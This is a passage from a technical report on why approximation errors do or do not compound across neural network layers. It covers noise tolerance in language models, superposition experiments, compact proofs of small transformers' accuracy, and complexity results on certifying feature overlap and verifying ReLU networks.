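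To check the method, the researchers applied it to a small network with known features. The network uses only 1,024 neurons to remove noise from inputs in which two of 4,096 to 16,384 features are active. For its true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. When the test directions overlapped with the true features by only about 0.8, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The values measured in language models could therefore understate the effect if the test directions were slightly wrong. But this network is built to remove noise and uses an unusual activation function, so its exact values may not carry over to language models.

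The measured effect is small for two directions: with p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single direction to break the plateau. The difference should grow as the perturbation spreads over more directions. The experiments covered only pairs, but if the formula also holds for 100 directions, an even mixture would have to be 100^(1/2 − 1/p), or about 1.35, times as large as a single direction.

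Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus may have another cause. Later layers might pull any slightly unusual activation back towards the region where real activations lie. This would also correct errors, but it would not depend on feature directions. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. A high p may therefore be necessary for a direction to be a feature, but it is not sufficient.

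Ferreira da Silva reported a later test in Qwen3.6-27B, in which the method did not identify directions from the J-lens as features. The J-lens is a technique from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token. Because it otherwise seems to work well, the result lowered the researchers' confidence in both methods.

The experiments add a single perturbation at one position in an early layer, whereas rounding adds new errors at every position in every layer, which are harder for the network to absorb. A network that barely responds to perturbations in most directions can also still be very sensitive in a few others, such as those that Islam and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

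### Why training might favour tolerance

*Simple versus Short*, an essay on statistical learning theory, gives one reason why learning might favour error correction. The argument concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters. If two settings fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with more near neighbours that also fit well. A number called the learning coefficient measures this, and is lower when there are more such neighbours.

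The essay supposes that a machine running a program misreads one particular symbol with a small probability h each time it reads it. If a single misreading spoils the result, the chance of a wrong answer grows in proportion to h. If the program can recover from any single misreading, at least two must occur, so the chance grows only in proportion to h². Keeping the chance of a wrong answer below about 1% requires h below about 1% for the first program, but only below about 10% for the second. The second program therefore has more neighbours that work almost as well, and Bayesian learning gives it more weight even if both programs are equally long.

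It is uncertain how far this applies to neural networks. The essay notes that nobody knows whether the usual training procedure shares this preference. The errors it considers also affect the program itself, which corresponds to a network's weights rather than its activations. However, changing one layer's weights causes errors in the activations that later layers receive, so a network that tolerates weight changes must also tolerate at least some activation errors. The essay mentions "backup heads", attention components that take over when others stop working, as a possible example of error correction in transformers.

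Training can also expose a network to noise directly. Arora and colleagues used dropout in the last layers of VGG-19, which may have contributed to the network's tolerance of noise. Maksimov and colleagues report that nη was above 1 in their networks regardless of shape, and that in earlier work only noise during training changed the weights enough to bring nη below 1.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

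Interference between features would be another source of noise during training. A network that computes more functions than it has neurons has to keep this interference small, which could lead it to learn error correction. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks compute more functions than they have neurons, even in very small examples.

In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time. A simple solution is to compute 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignore the others. The trained network had a lower error than this solution, so it seemed to compute all 100 functions in superposition.

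Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The network's residual connection added a little of each input to the other outputs, which had the same effect as adding a mixture of the inputs to the targets. The neurons reduced the error by learning part of that mixture. Without the mixture, the network did no better than the simple solution. When Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixture and then continued training without it, its advantage over the simple solution disappeared immediately.

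*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removes the residual connection and trains the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the usual average square, which penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose the simple solution makes an error of 1 on half of the outputs and none on the rest, so that both averages are 0.5. A shared solution that makes the same error on every output has a lower average square if that error is below 0.71, and a lower average fourth power if it is below 0.84. Training on the fourth power is therefore more likely to favour the shared solution.

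With this change, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. The simple solution's error was about 28 times as large as the network's. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also led to a shared solution. The ordinary squared error led back to the simple one.

The researchers could largely explain how the network works. Each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. The output weights identify the input from the set of active neurons. When the researchers moved the activations caused by one input to the neurons of a second input, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input. A description consisting of the list of sets and three numbers reproduced the network's behaviour with 1.13 times the network's error.

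The two papers are compatible, and Heimersheim is an author of both. Together they indicate that a small network can learn to compute in superposition, depending on the error measure used in training. Language models are trained with neither of these measures, so the result does not show whether they compute in superposition.

The sets of neurons resemble the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' constructions, but the network has only one hidden layer and no correction layer. The network limits interference by making every active output slightly too small, which also shrinks the leakage into inactive outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether a deeper network would develop anything like the correction layers.

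## Why proofs about networks suffer from compounding errors

Experiments with random noise show how a network responds to the noise and inputs that researchers tried. A proof has to cover every input in its claim, so researchers usually reason about a simplified description of the network and bound how far the real network can differ from it. They must assume that whatever the description omits takes the most harmful value they have not ruled out. The proof has to allow for that value at every step, even though a network rarely produces it.

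### Interval propagation

Interval propagation is a simple way to do this. It replaces each activation with a lower and an upper bound and carries these bounds from layer to layer.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, p = 3 and q = 1, each with an error of up to 0.1. The first layer computes a = p + q and b = p − q. The second computes c = (a + b)/2 and d = (a − b)/2, which gives back p and q. All the values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

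| Activation | Exact value | Limits from interval propagation | True limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| b | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| c | 3 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| d | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The limits become too wide in the second layer. For c to reach 3.2, a must be 4.2, which requires q to be 1.1, and b must be 2.2, which requires q to be 0.9. The calculation allows q to have both values at once because the intervals don't record that a and b depend on the same q. Each further pair of such layers doubles the width again. Without ReLU, the limits after ten pairs would be about 102 on either side of the exact value, while the true error would still be at most 0.1.

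Splitting the inputs into cases gives narrower intervals. For example, if a ReLU's input might be positive or negative, a verifier can treat the two possibilities separately, but 100 such neurons can produce up to 2^100 combinations. Jason Gross, a researcher in software verification and interpretability, told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that earlier proofs about networks relied on interval propagation and this kind of case analysis.

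### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried to do better by first working out how a particular network computes its answers. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention layer, a residual stream of 32 dimensions and no feed-forward layer. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

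The networks attend more to larger numbers, and copy the number they attend to into the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

A proof in this work consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the list of weights, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They do not count the time people spend studying the network. They score tightness by dividing the accuracy the program guarantees by the true accuracy, so a perfect proof scores 1. They treat arithmetic as exact and leave rounding errors to future work.

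Even without any understanding of the network, there is a trade-off between length and tightness. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, and running it on half of them guarantees about half of that. An explanation is useful if it gives a better guarantee for the same amount of computation. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
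|---|---|---|
| Brute force (every input) | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Quadratic treatment of attention | 2^21 | 0.316 |
| Low-rank treatment of the direct path, using singular values only | 2^21 | 0.0000034 |

The cubic proof is so named because the computation it needs grows as the cube of the number of possible input values, here 64. It requires little understanding of the network beyond the fact that it gets the right answer by attending to a single number. Because of this, the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes about 4 million times less computation than brute force and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The same strategy works for longer sequences. For a network that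 finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

The sub-cubic proof uses 16 times fewer operations still, too few to go through every combination of three numbers. It has to examine parts of the network separately and assume the worst for each. For example, the last number in the sequence affects the output directly through the residual stream, while the largest affects it through attention. The proof pairs every possible largest number with the most harmful last number, even when that pair would do no harm, so the guarantee drops to 0.702.

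This is the same problem as with q. Suppose the output is the sum of two parts, one close to y and the other close to −y, where y can be anything from −10 to 10. The sum is always close to 0, but minimising each part separately gives about −20, because it uses y = −10 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. The mean+diff trick moves most of the shared variation into one of the parts before minimising. Without this trick, the guarantee halves to 0.349.

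The proof strategy in the last row of the table guarantees a correct answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. It replaces the direct effect of the last number with a simple pattern, then uses a crude limit for the remainder. The direct effect is so small that it barely affects the networks' performance, but the proof fails because its limit on this effect is too loose.

Experiments usually test an explanation by replacing the unexplained part of a network with zeros or averages. When researchers set the part of attention that depends on a number's position to zero, the average accuracy changed from 0.9992 to 0.9993. They describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation" because it instead sets the unexplained parts to the values that hurt performance most, so an explanation can pass the experimental test easily and still give a useless guarantee.

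### Four matrices that look like noise

Attention is the clearest example of how the errors in a proof compound. For each possible last number, the network has a score for each number it might attend to, and these scores form a 64-by-64 table. In the network the researchers studied most closely, this table is almost rank one, meaning that every entry is almost exactly a value for its row multiplied by a value for its column. The row values are nearly equal and the column values rise steadily, so the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

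The table's singular values measure how good this approximation is. The first, about 7,440, is the largest factor by which the table stretches any vector. The second, just under 15, is the largest factor for vectors at right angles to the one it stretches most.

The table is the product of four smaller matrices, and the network does not store this product. The proofs that need the least computation are designed to avoid multiplying the matrices out. The researchers therefore separated the main patterns from each matrix and combined those patterns with little computation. This left a product of four remainders that look like noise. Attention depends only on differences between scores, so the relevant error is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of this product.

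The true value is under 1.85. This is harmless, because the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next. The methods for bounding it give very different results:

| Method | Limit on the error | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out all four, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
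| Add up absolute values through all four remainders | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four remainders | 2,732 | 390 |

The 43 is a product of largest stretches, like the bound of 2^48 for a random ReLU network, and is too high for the same reason. The 97 is too high because each entry in a product of matrices is a sum of terms with mixed signs, which partly cancel, and taking absolute values removes that cancellation. By the square-root law, a sum of 32 terms of equal size with random signs is typically 5.7 times smaller than the sum of their sizes. Multiplying four matrices involves three such sums in a row, so the proof leaves out cancellation three times.

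The quadratic treatment of attention uses the absolute-value method. With a limit of 97, the proof cannot rule out the network choosing a number 14 below the largest. It can therefore guarantee a correct answer only when the largest number is more than about 14 above the others, which is true of a little over a third of sequences. This fraction is close to the guaranteed accuracy of 0.316, so the loose limit on the remainders probably explains most of the lost accuracy in the guarantee.

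The results for all 151 networks support this explanation. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were generally tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to rank one and so left a smaller remainder.

Filan objected that multiplying four matrices takes little computation compared with running a network on every input. Gross agreed that it doesn't take that much, even in large networks. It becomes a serious problem when nonlinear functions such as ReLU come between the matrices, because the matrices can't then be multiplied into a single table and the proof has to account for how the nonlinear functions might interact. This can take as much computation as running the network on every input. The attention example therefore shows the problem in a case where researchers can still calculate the right answer and compare it with the limits.

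### How random was the noise?

The remainders look random, and their entries roughly follow a bell curve. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random numbers from the same distribution and multiplied the matrices again. Over 100 trials, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real matrices gave 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders had some structure.

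The errors were larger for larger numbers. The researchers suggest this is because, when the largest number in a sequence is high, it is usually further from the next largest, so a little noise does less harm. Training may therefore have done little to remove noise there.

In this network, an estimate that treated the remainders as random would have been about 30% too low, while the limit of 97 was more than 50 times too high. But an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and nobody could have known how low this one was without multiplying out the matrices.

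The researchers call this problem compounding structureless noise and expect it to be common. They speculate that in many cases nobody could give a "short human-interpretable description for why random noise or approximation errors do not compound" from layer to layer. Their only citation for this is to the error-correction results of Hänni and colleagues, which they describe as being about randomly initialised networks, although those correction layers are built around known features. Their own experiment is better evidence, but it covers only four matrices within a single attention layer and does not show how errors behave across many layers. It also shows only that the methods they tried were loose, and a better method might exist.

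Gross gave Filan another example of something that is usually true but takes a lot of computation to check. Parts of a network that are useful for one input can interfere with other inputs, so a proof needs to show that their directions hardly overlap. Random directions almost always satisfy this, but confirming it for a particular set means comparing every pair, and 65,536 directions make about 2 billion pairs. Gross said that finding a substantially faster check for arbitrary directions would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

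### A ReLU layer as an integral

The transformers that find the largest number have no ReLU layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a ReLU layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), in a network that adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of this layer, but could only confirm its behaviour by running every input.

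Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, which is the area under a curve. The network represents numbers as angles and works with a few frequencies k. Each neuron handles one angle φ and contributes one narrow rectangle to the area. If there were infinitely many neurons, their contribution to the score of a possible answer c would be

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

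where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

The real layer has 512 neurons, so its rectangles only approximate the area. The researchers split ReLU into a linear part, which they could simplify separately, and an absolute-value part. The curve for the absolute-value part has a slope of at most 2, so it differs from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron evaluates it. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c. The explanation therefore covers a nonlinear layer without separate cases for each ReLU.

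The limit is still loose. For the four frequencies in the main network, the guaranteed limit on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. A guarantee below 1 still contains some information, but these were 11 to 16 times the actual error. One reason is that the rectangles are too crowded in some places and too sparse in others. Errors in neighbouring places partly cancel, but the researchers did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, so the proof adds the errors up instead.

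The explanation also held for many other networks. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more and selected those in which every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched. In most of these, the integral was a good approximation. The median guaranteed upper bound on the error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

### An idealised network and its distance from the real one

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) separates the explanation of a network from the error more clearly. Its main networks each have one ReLU layer and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

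Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation. It then calculates that network's margin, the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. Finally, it bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If this difference is too small to close the gap, the real network must also give the right answer.

Symmetry makes the margin easy to calculate. Changing the idealised network's two inputs only changes which answer gets which score, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs. The real network is only approximately symmetric, so the bound on the difference between the two networks has to cover the deviations from symmetry.

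The proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The lower guarantees for the other networks could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the limit on the difference is too loose. Wu and colleagues could not find a useful guarantee using two earlier explanations of the same kind of network.

According to Gross, the calculations that bound the difference are tedious but were the same in all three projects. He expects them to carry over to other networks that multiply matrices. Explaining how a network finds the right answer takes new work for each task, and he considers the nonlinear layers the hardest part to compress. But each of these two networks has only one ReLU layer, so that layer's errors never pass through another ReLU layer.

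### From single layers to language models

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the approach to a language model with several layers. It uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe the activations of many layers with a single list of features. Researchers would no longer have to write a new proof for every model if they had a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof.

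The recipe limits the size ε(l) of the description's error after layer l:

ε(l) ≤ K(l) ε(l−1) + t(l)

Here t(l) is the new error, which is how far the layer's output would be from the crosscoder's description of it if the layer's input exactly matched the description of the previous layer. K(l) is the largest factor by which the layer can increase the difference between any two inputs. This is the error recursion from the start of the report, but it tracks only the sizes of the errors and not their directions. Old and new errors therefore can't cancel, and the recursion multiplies the old error by K(l) at every layer, even if the layer would shrink the actual error.

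The recipe calculates the new error in a feed-forward layer by treating one dominant feature as determining what each neuron does and counting the other features' contributions to that neuron as error. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total contribution on average. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty for interactions between features. This raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase.

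Even so, the guarantee for the full model was vacuous, meaning that it ruled nothing out, although the limits within a single feed-forward layer were informative. The recipe also lacks a complete treatment of attention and normalisation. Early in the project, Gross had told Filan that the guarantees would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were data points, because interval propagation would quickly make them useless. The project therefore concentrated on the interactions between features, which can show where an explanation is incomplete even if the full proof fails.

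Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by checking each layer separately. They examine sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins for parts of GPT-2 and other models. For each layer, they define a region around the activations that a sentence produces when synonyms replace some of its words. A verifier calculates an upper limit on the largest difference between the stand-in and the real computation in this region, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit.

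In GPT-2 both limits rose in later layers, so the verifier's weakness does not fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the later stand-ins are less faithful, perhaps too unfaithful to interpret. However, they measured absolute differences, so part of the increase may come from the growth of the residual stream. Training one sparse autoencoder with the verifier's limit as part of its objective reduced the upper limit by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of its twenty most active features that the feature would stay among the top twenty when the wording changed. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose prediction for the next token changed in 21% of cases after a single synonym replacement.

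These guarantees don't cover how errors add up across layers. The verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer from that layer's own activations. To give a guarantee for the whole model, a verifier would have to carry the region for the original sentence through every attention and feed-forward layer, and the limits could widen at each one.

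## Whether a short explanation of non-compounding exists

Gross and colleagues speculated that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't compound. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a short explanation. It could be a theorem about most random networks, a certificate someone can check for one particular network, or a description a person can follow.

A network can have one of these without the others. Suppose a programmer fills a network with the output of a standard random number generator seeded with 7. That sentence describes every weight, and anyone can follow it, but it gives no quick way to bound the network's errors. Conversely, a certificate can bound the errors without being understandable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge explanations of networks, measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of a compact proof and its simplicity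 by the computation the proof takes. A long list of numbers that no person understands could do well on both measures. Gross told Filan that a compact proof compresses the computation of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A crosscoder can therefore be larger than the network and still shorten the proof.

### A few lines that cover most random networks

We consider a ReLU network without biases, whose weights are independent normal random variables with mean zero and variance 2/n. We choose an input and a small error independently of the weights, then follow the error through the layers.

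1. ReLU passes on a neuron's error if the neuron's weighted sum h is positive, and blocks it otherwise. Reversing the signs of all the neuron's incoming weights gives an equally likely network, in which h and the error both change sign. On average, ReLU therefore removes exactly half of the squared error.
2. The next n neurons have weights of variance 2/n, so on average they double the squared error that is left.
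3. The average squared error therefore stays the same from layer to layer.
4. A quantity that is never negative can exceed 100 times its average in at most 1% of cases. In at least 99% of networks, the error's length therefore grows no more than tenfold, whether the network has 10 layers or 1,000.

If every layer also adds a small error of length δ in an independent random direction, the average squared length of the total error after L layers is Lδ². In 99% of networks, the total error is at most ten times the baseline of δ√L. This argument works at any width, while the mean-field calculation of the gain needed wide layers.

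There is a short, understandable theorem about most random networks. It doesn't guarantee the result for a particular set of weights, because they may be among the 1% it doesn't cover. A sharper inequality would shrink that share, but not to zero. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs or errors that someone picks after seeing the weights.

### Checking a million directions

The gap between most networks and one network also appears in a simpler problem. Suppose a layer with 10,000 dimensions represents a million features, each with a random direction. Two of these directions typically overlap by 0.01, but the largest overlap among the roughly 5 × 10¹¹ pairs should be about 0.07.

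An upper limit on the overlaps takes two lines to prove. The chance that one pair overlaps by more than t is at most 2exp(−10,000t²/2). For t = 0.09, multiplying this bound by the number of pairs gives about 3 in a million, so almost every such list of directions has no overlap above 0.09.

To be certain about one particular list, someone has to compare the directions in it. Each comparison takes 10,000 multiplications, so comparing every pair takes 5 × 10¹⁵. Cheaper checks exist, but they guarantee less:

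| Check | Multiplications | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 5 × 10¹⁵ | The exact largest overlap |
| Compute the sum of all squared overlaps | 5 × 10¹³ | The exact average squared overlap |
| Compare a million random pairs and find none above 0.09 | 10¹⁰ | With 95% confidence, at most 3 pairs in a million are above 0.09 |

The check in the middle row takes less computation because the sum of squared overlaps can also be computed from a 10,000-by-10,000 table. But the sum is about 50 million, and two identical directions would add only 1 to it. The check in the last row could miss more than a million bad pairs. Both checks give good evidence about typical combinations of features but poor evidence about the worst combination.

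The full check here takes 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which a modern AI chip can do in under a minute, but it is still long by the standard of compact proofs. It takes half a million multiplications for each of the 10¹⁰ numbers in the list, and the total grows with the square of the number of features.

### Many features at once

Pairs are only part of the problem, because small overlaps can add up when many features are present. A stronger condition comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct signals from few measurements. Make the N feature directions the columns of a matrix A with M rows, one for each dimension. If the vector x lists how strongly each feature is present, Ax is the activation vector. The matrix has the restricted isometry property with sparsity s and distortion δ if

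(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most s non-zero entries. For δ below 1, this means that no combination of up to s features can cancel out.

Random matrices almost always have this property for s up to a constant times δ²M/log N. The simplest way to certify the property uses the largest overlap μ between any two features. Each of s features interferes with s − 1 others, so the distortion is at most (s − 1)μ. With an overlap of 0.07, this bound stays below 1 only up to 15 features, but a standard inequality for random matrices implies that nearly all matrices of this size have the property for at least 50. The gap widens in higher dimensions because the number of features this method can certify grows roughly as √M, while the true limit grows roughly as M.

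*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) describes a certificate that covers more features but takes more computation. This "lazy algorithm" finds the worst distortion among all sets of r features and multiplies it by (s − 1)/(r − 1). With r = 2, it is the same as the overlap certificate. By a rough estimate, checking all 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three would increase the number of features covered from 15 to about 20. Covering 50 would require checking sets of about 15 features, and there are more than 10⁷⁰ of those.

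Ding and colleagues give evidence that no method can do much better. They conclude that certification takes time N^(s²/M), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, so doubling s quadruples the exponent. They consider a random matrix altered so that one hidden combination of about s features almost cancels out. A certifier must reject this matrix and accept most truly random ones, so it could tell the two kinds apart. Ding and colleagues proved that polynomials in the matrix entries cannot do this unless their degree is at least about s²/M. Other methods are only conjectured to be as limited, but such polynomials match the best known algorithms for many similar problems.

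Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016) had already found a barrier near √M in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, assuming that unusually dense parts of a graph are hard to find. They allow a certifier to reject up to a third of random matrices, as long as it never accepts a bad one. Even with this allowance, certification appears to take impractically long.

These two results concern the time it takes to decide from the matrix alone whether it has the property. For a compact proof, only the time to check the argument matters, so a certificate could be short even if finding it took centuries. Worst-case results are more directly relevant. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) showed that testing an arbitrary matrix is NP-hard, and *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extended this to distinguishing matrices with the property from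 matrices that are far from having it. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) reports that deciding whether a matrix has the property with some distortion below 1 is coNP-complete. So unless the problem classes NP and coNP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt, some matrices have the property but no certificate that is both short and quick to check. This leaves open whether typical random matrices have one.

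### Noise does not make verification easy

Verifying that a ReLU network's output stays below a limit for every input in some range is also NP-hard, but the networks used to prove this have carefully chosen weights that encode logic puzzles. A little random noise might spoil the encoding and make verification easy. A similar effect explains why the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, is fast in practice despite its slow worst cases.

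*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, July 2026) rules out this hope for exact verification, even with one hidden layer. The theorem starts with weights between −1 and 1 and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. If an exact verifier took only polynomial time on average over the noise for every such network, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few computer scientists believe.

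The proof starts from a logic formula with m clauses, each of which holds if at least one of three conditions does. Four ReLUs per clause turn the formula into a network whose largest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all the clauses can hold at once from those in which at most 90% can. For these two kinds of formula, the largest output is m/3 and at most 0.3m, respectively. A limit halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

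Even if the noise in every weight pushed the output the same way, the total change would average at most about 0.009m. The noise therefore almost never changes the right answer, so a fast verifier for noisy networks would solve the original puzzle. Adding up errors this pessimistically makes compact proofs very loose, but it does no harm here because the margin grows as fast as the number of noisy weights.

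Soltanalian's theorem concerns networks that an adversary designs before noise is added to the weights. It does not predict how long verification takes for trained networks, and Soltanalian notes that training might leave margins that make verification easier. The theorem also does not rule out verifiers that sometimes return no answer. It does show that noise in the weights alone is not enough reason to expect a global property to be easy to verify.

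### Coincidences that need a reason

A certificate must never be wrong. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how networks behave, asks whether a weaker kind of explanation always exists. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Nobody has proved that the share is 10%, but mathematicians believe it is because they see no reason for any other value.

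The center's formal conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which rearrange the possible strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that does too. About 2^n of them should therefore do so, and the chance that none does is about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, that is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit in which none does presumably has some structure that prevents it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

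The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier that reads a circuit and a short string of advice. Every circuit with the coincidence must have some advice that the verifier accepts, and 99% of random circuits must have none. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

The 1% allowance makes accepted advice weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the others. It should have about one case on average, with a 1/e (37%) chance of having none. Advice that points out the unchanged bits makes the coincidence plausible, so the verifier should accept it, even though most such circuits lack the coincidence. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

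The Alignment Research Center does not require people to understand the advice in its conjecture, so the advice is close to a certificate. The conjecture could therefore be true even if Gross and colleagues are right that there is no description that people can follow.

The principle also applies only to surprising properties. Small errors in a random ReLU network are no coincidence, because we would expect them from cancellation and a gain of 1. The principle therefore gives no reason to look for a further explanation in the weights. Errors much smaller than those random weights would produce are more like a coincidence. Chen and colleagues measured such errors in the trained Qwen3-32B and found a reason for them in the layers' responses.

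### When random networks look like random functions

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) extended the conjecture to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They considered very wide networks without biases, with weights scaled so that the activations keep a constant length. After many layers, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over standard normal inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU meets it only after its average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, is subtracted.

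The proof is another short argument about most random networks. It writes the correlation map as a power series

C(k) = p₀ + p₁k + p₂k² + …

where k is the correlation between two inputs at one layer and C(k) is their correlation at the next. The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The constant p₀ is the square of the activation function's average, divided by the average of its square. For ReLU it is 0.32, so the outputs can't become independent. If the activation function averages zero, p₀ is zero, and repeated layers bring every correlation between −1 and 1 towards zero.

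The same series determines what happens to small errors, although Dunbar and Aaronson do not discuss them. The squared gain χ is the slope of the map at k = 1, which is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ and so on. If p₀ is zero and the function is nonlinear, this slope is always above 1, so random networks with nearly independent outputs are chaotic and small errors in them compound. Plain ReLU has a χ of exactly 1, and errors stay small. Shifted ReLU, which only subtracts a constant and rescales the weights to match, has a χ of 1.47, so errors grow by a factor of 1.21 per layer and roughly 460-fold over 32 layers.

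The independence is only approximate. Dunbar and Aaronson's derivation leaves out some effects of finite width, and the remaining dependence shrinks only as 1/n. Making it exponentially small, as it is in random reversible circuits, may require exponentially wide networks.

Their version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposed coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. As worded, it seems to need a rarer property. There are 2^n inputs, and each makes all the outputs negative with probability 2^(−n). If the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by chance, far more than the 1% that the conjecture allows. The property would be rare if it instead required that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative.

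### Random and trained weights

The speculation by Gross and colleagues is too pessimistic for random networks as a group, because the four-step argument above is a short, human-readable explanation of why errors do not compound in most random ReLU networks. But the argument cannot replace the calculation in one of their proofs, which must also be valid for very unlucky weights.

The speculation is more plausible for certificates that cover every input to one network, though how plausible depends on how many features are present at once. Up to about √M features, comparing all the pairs is enough, and the computation grows only with the square of the number of features. Well above √M, evidence from Ding and colleagues suggests that no practical method can find a certificate, even though nearly every random matrix has the property. If only a few inputs matter, a certificate is unnecessary,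 because one can run the exact and approximate networks on those inputs and compare the results.

Trained networks are harder to explain because their weights are not random. The four-step argument requires that reversing the signs of a neuron's weights gives an equally likely network. Training chooses those signs to fit the data, so the argument fails at its first step. Weights that look random are not enough for the argument to hold, because the remainders in the largest-of-four network looked random but still had some structure.

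A trained matrix could contain the kind of hidden combination of features that Ding and colleagues consider, and no known fast test would reliably find it. In a truly random matrix, such a combination is so unlikely that it can be ignored, but that probability does not apply to a trained matrix. This does not mean that training produces such combinations.

Gross and colleagues mention PAC-Bayes bounds, which are theorems that give statistical guarantees about the networks a known random training procedure produces. These bounds are the closest counterpart to a theorem about most random networks, but they concern performance on new data and do not explain how an error changes from layer to layer.

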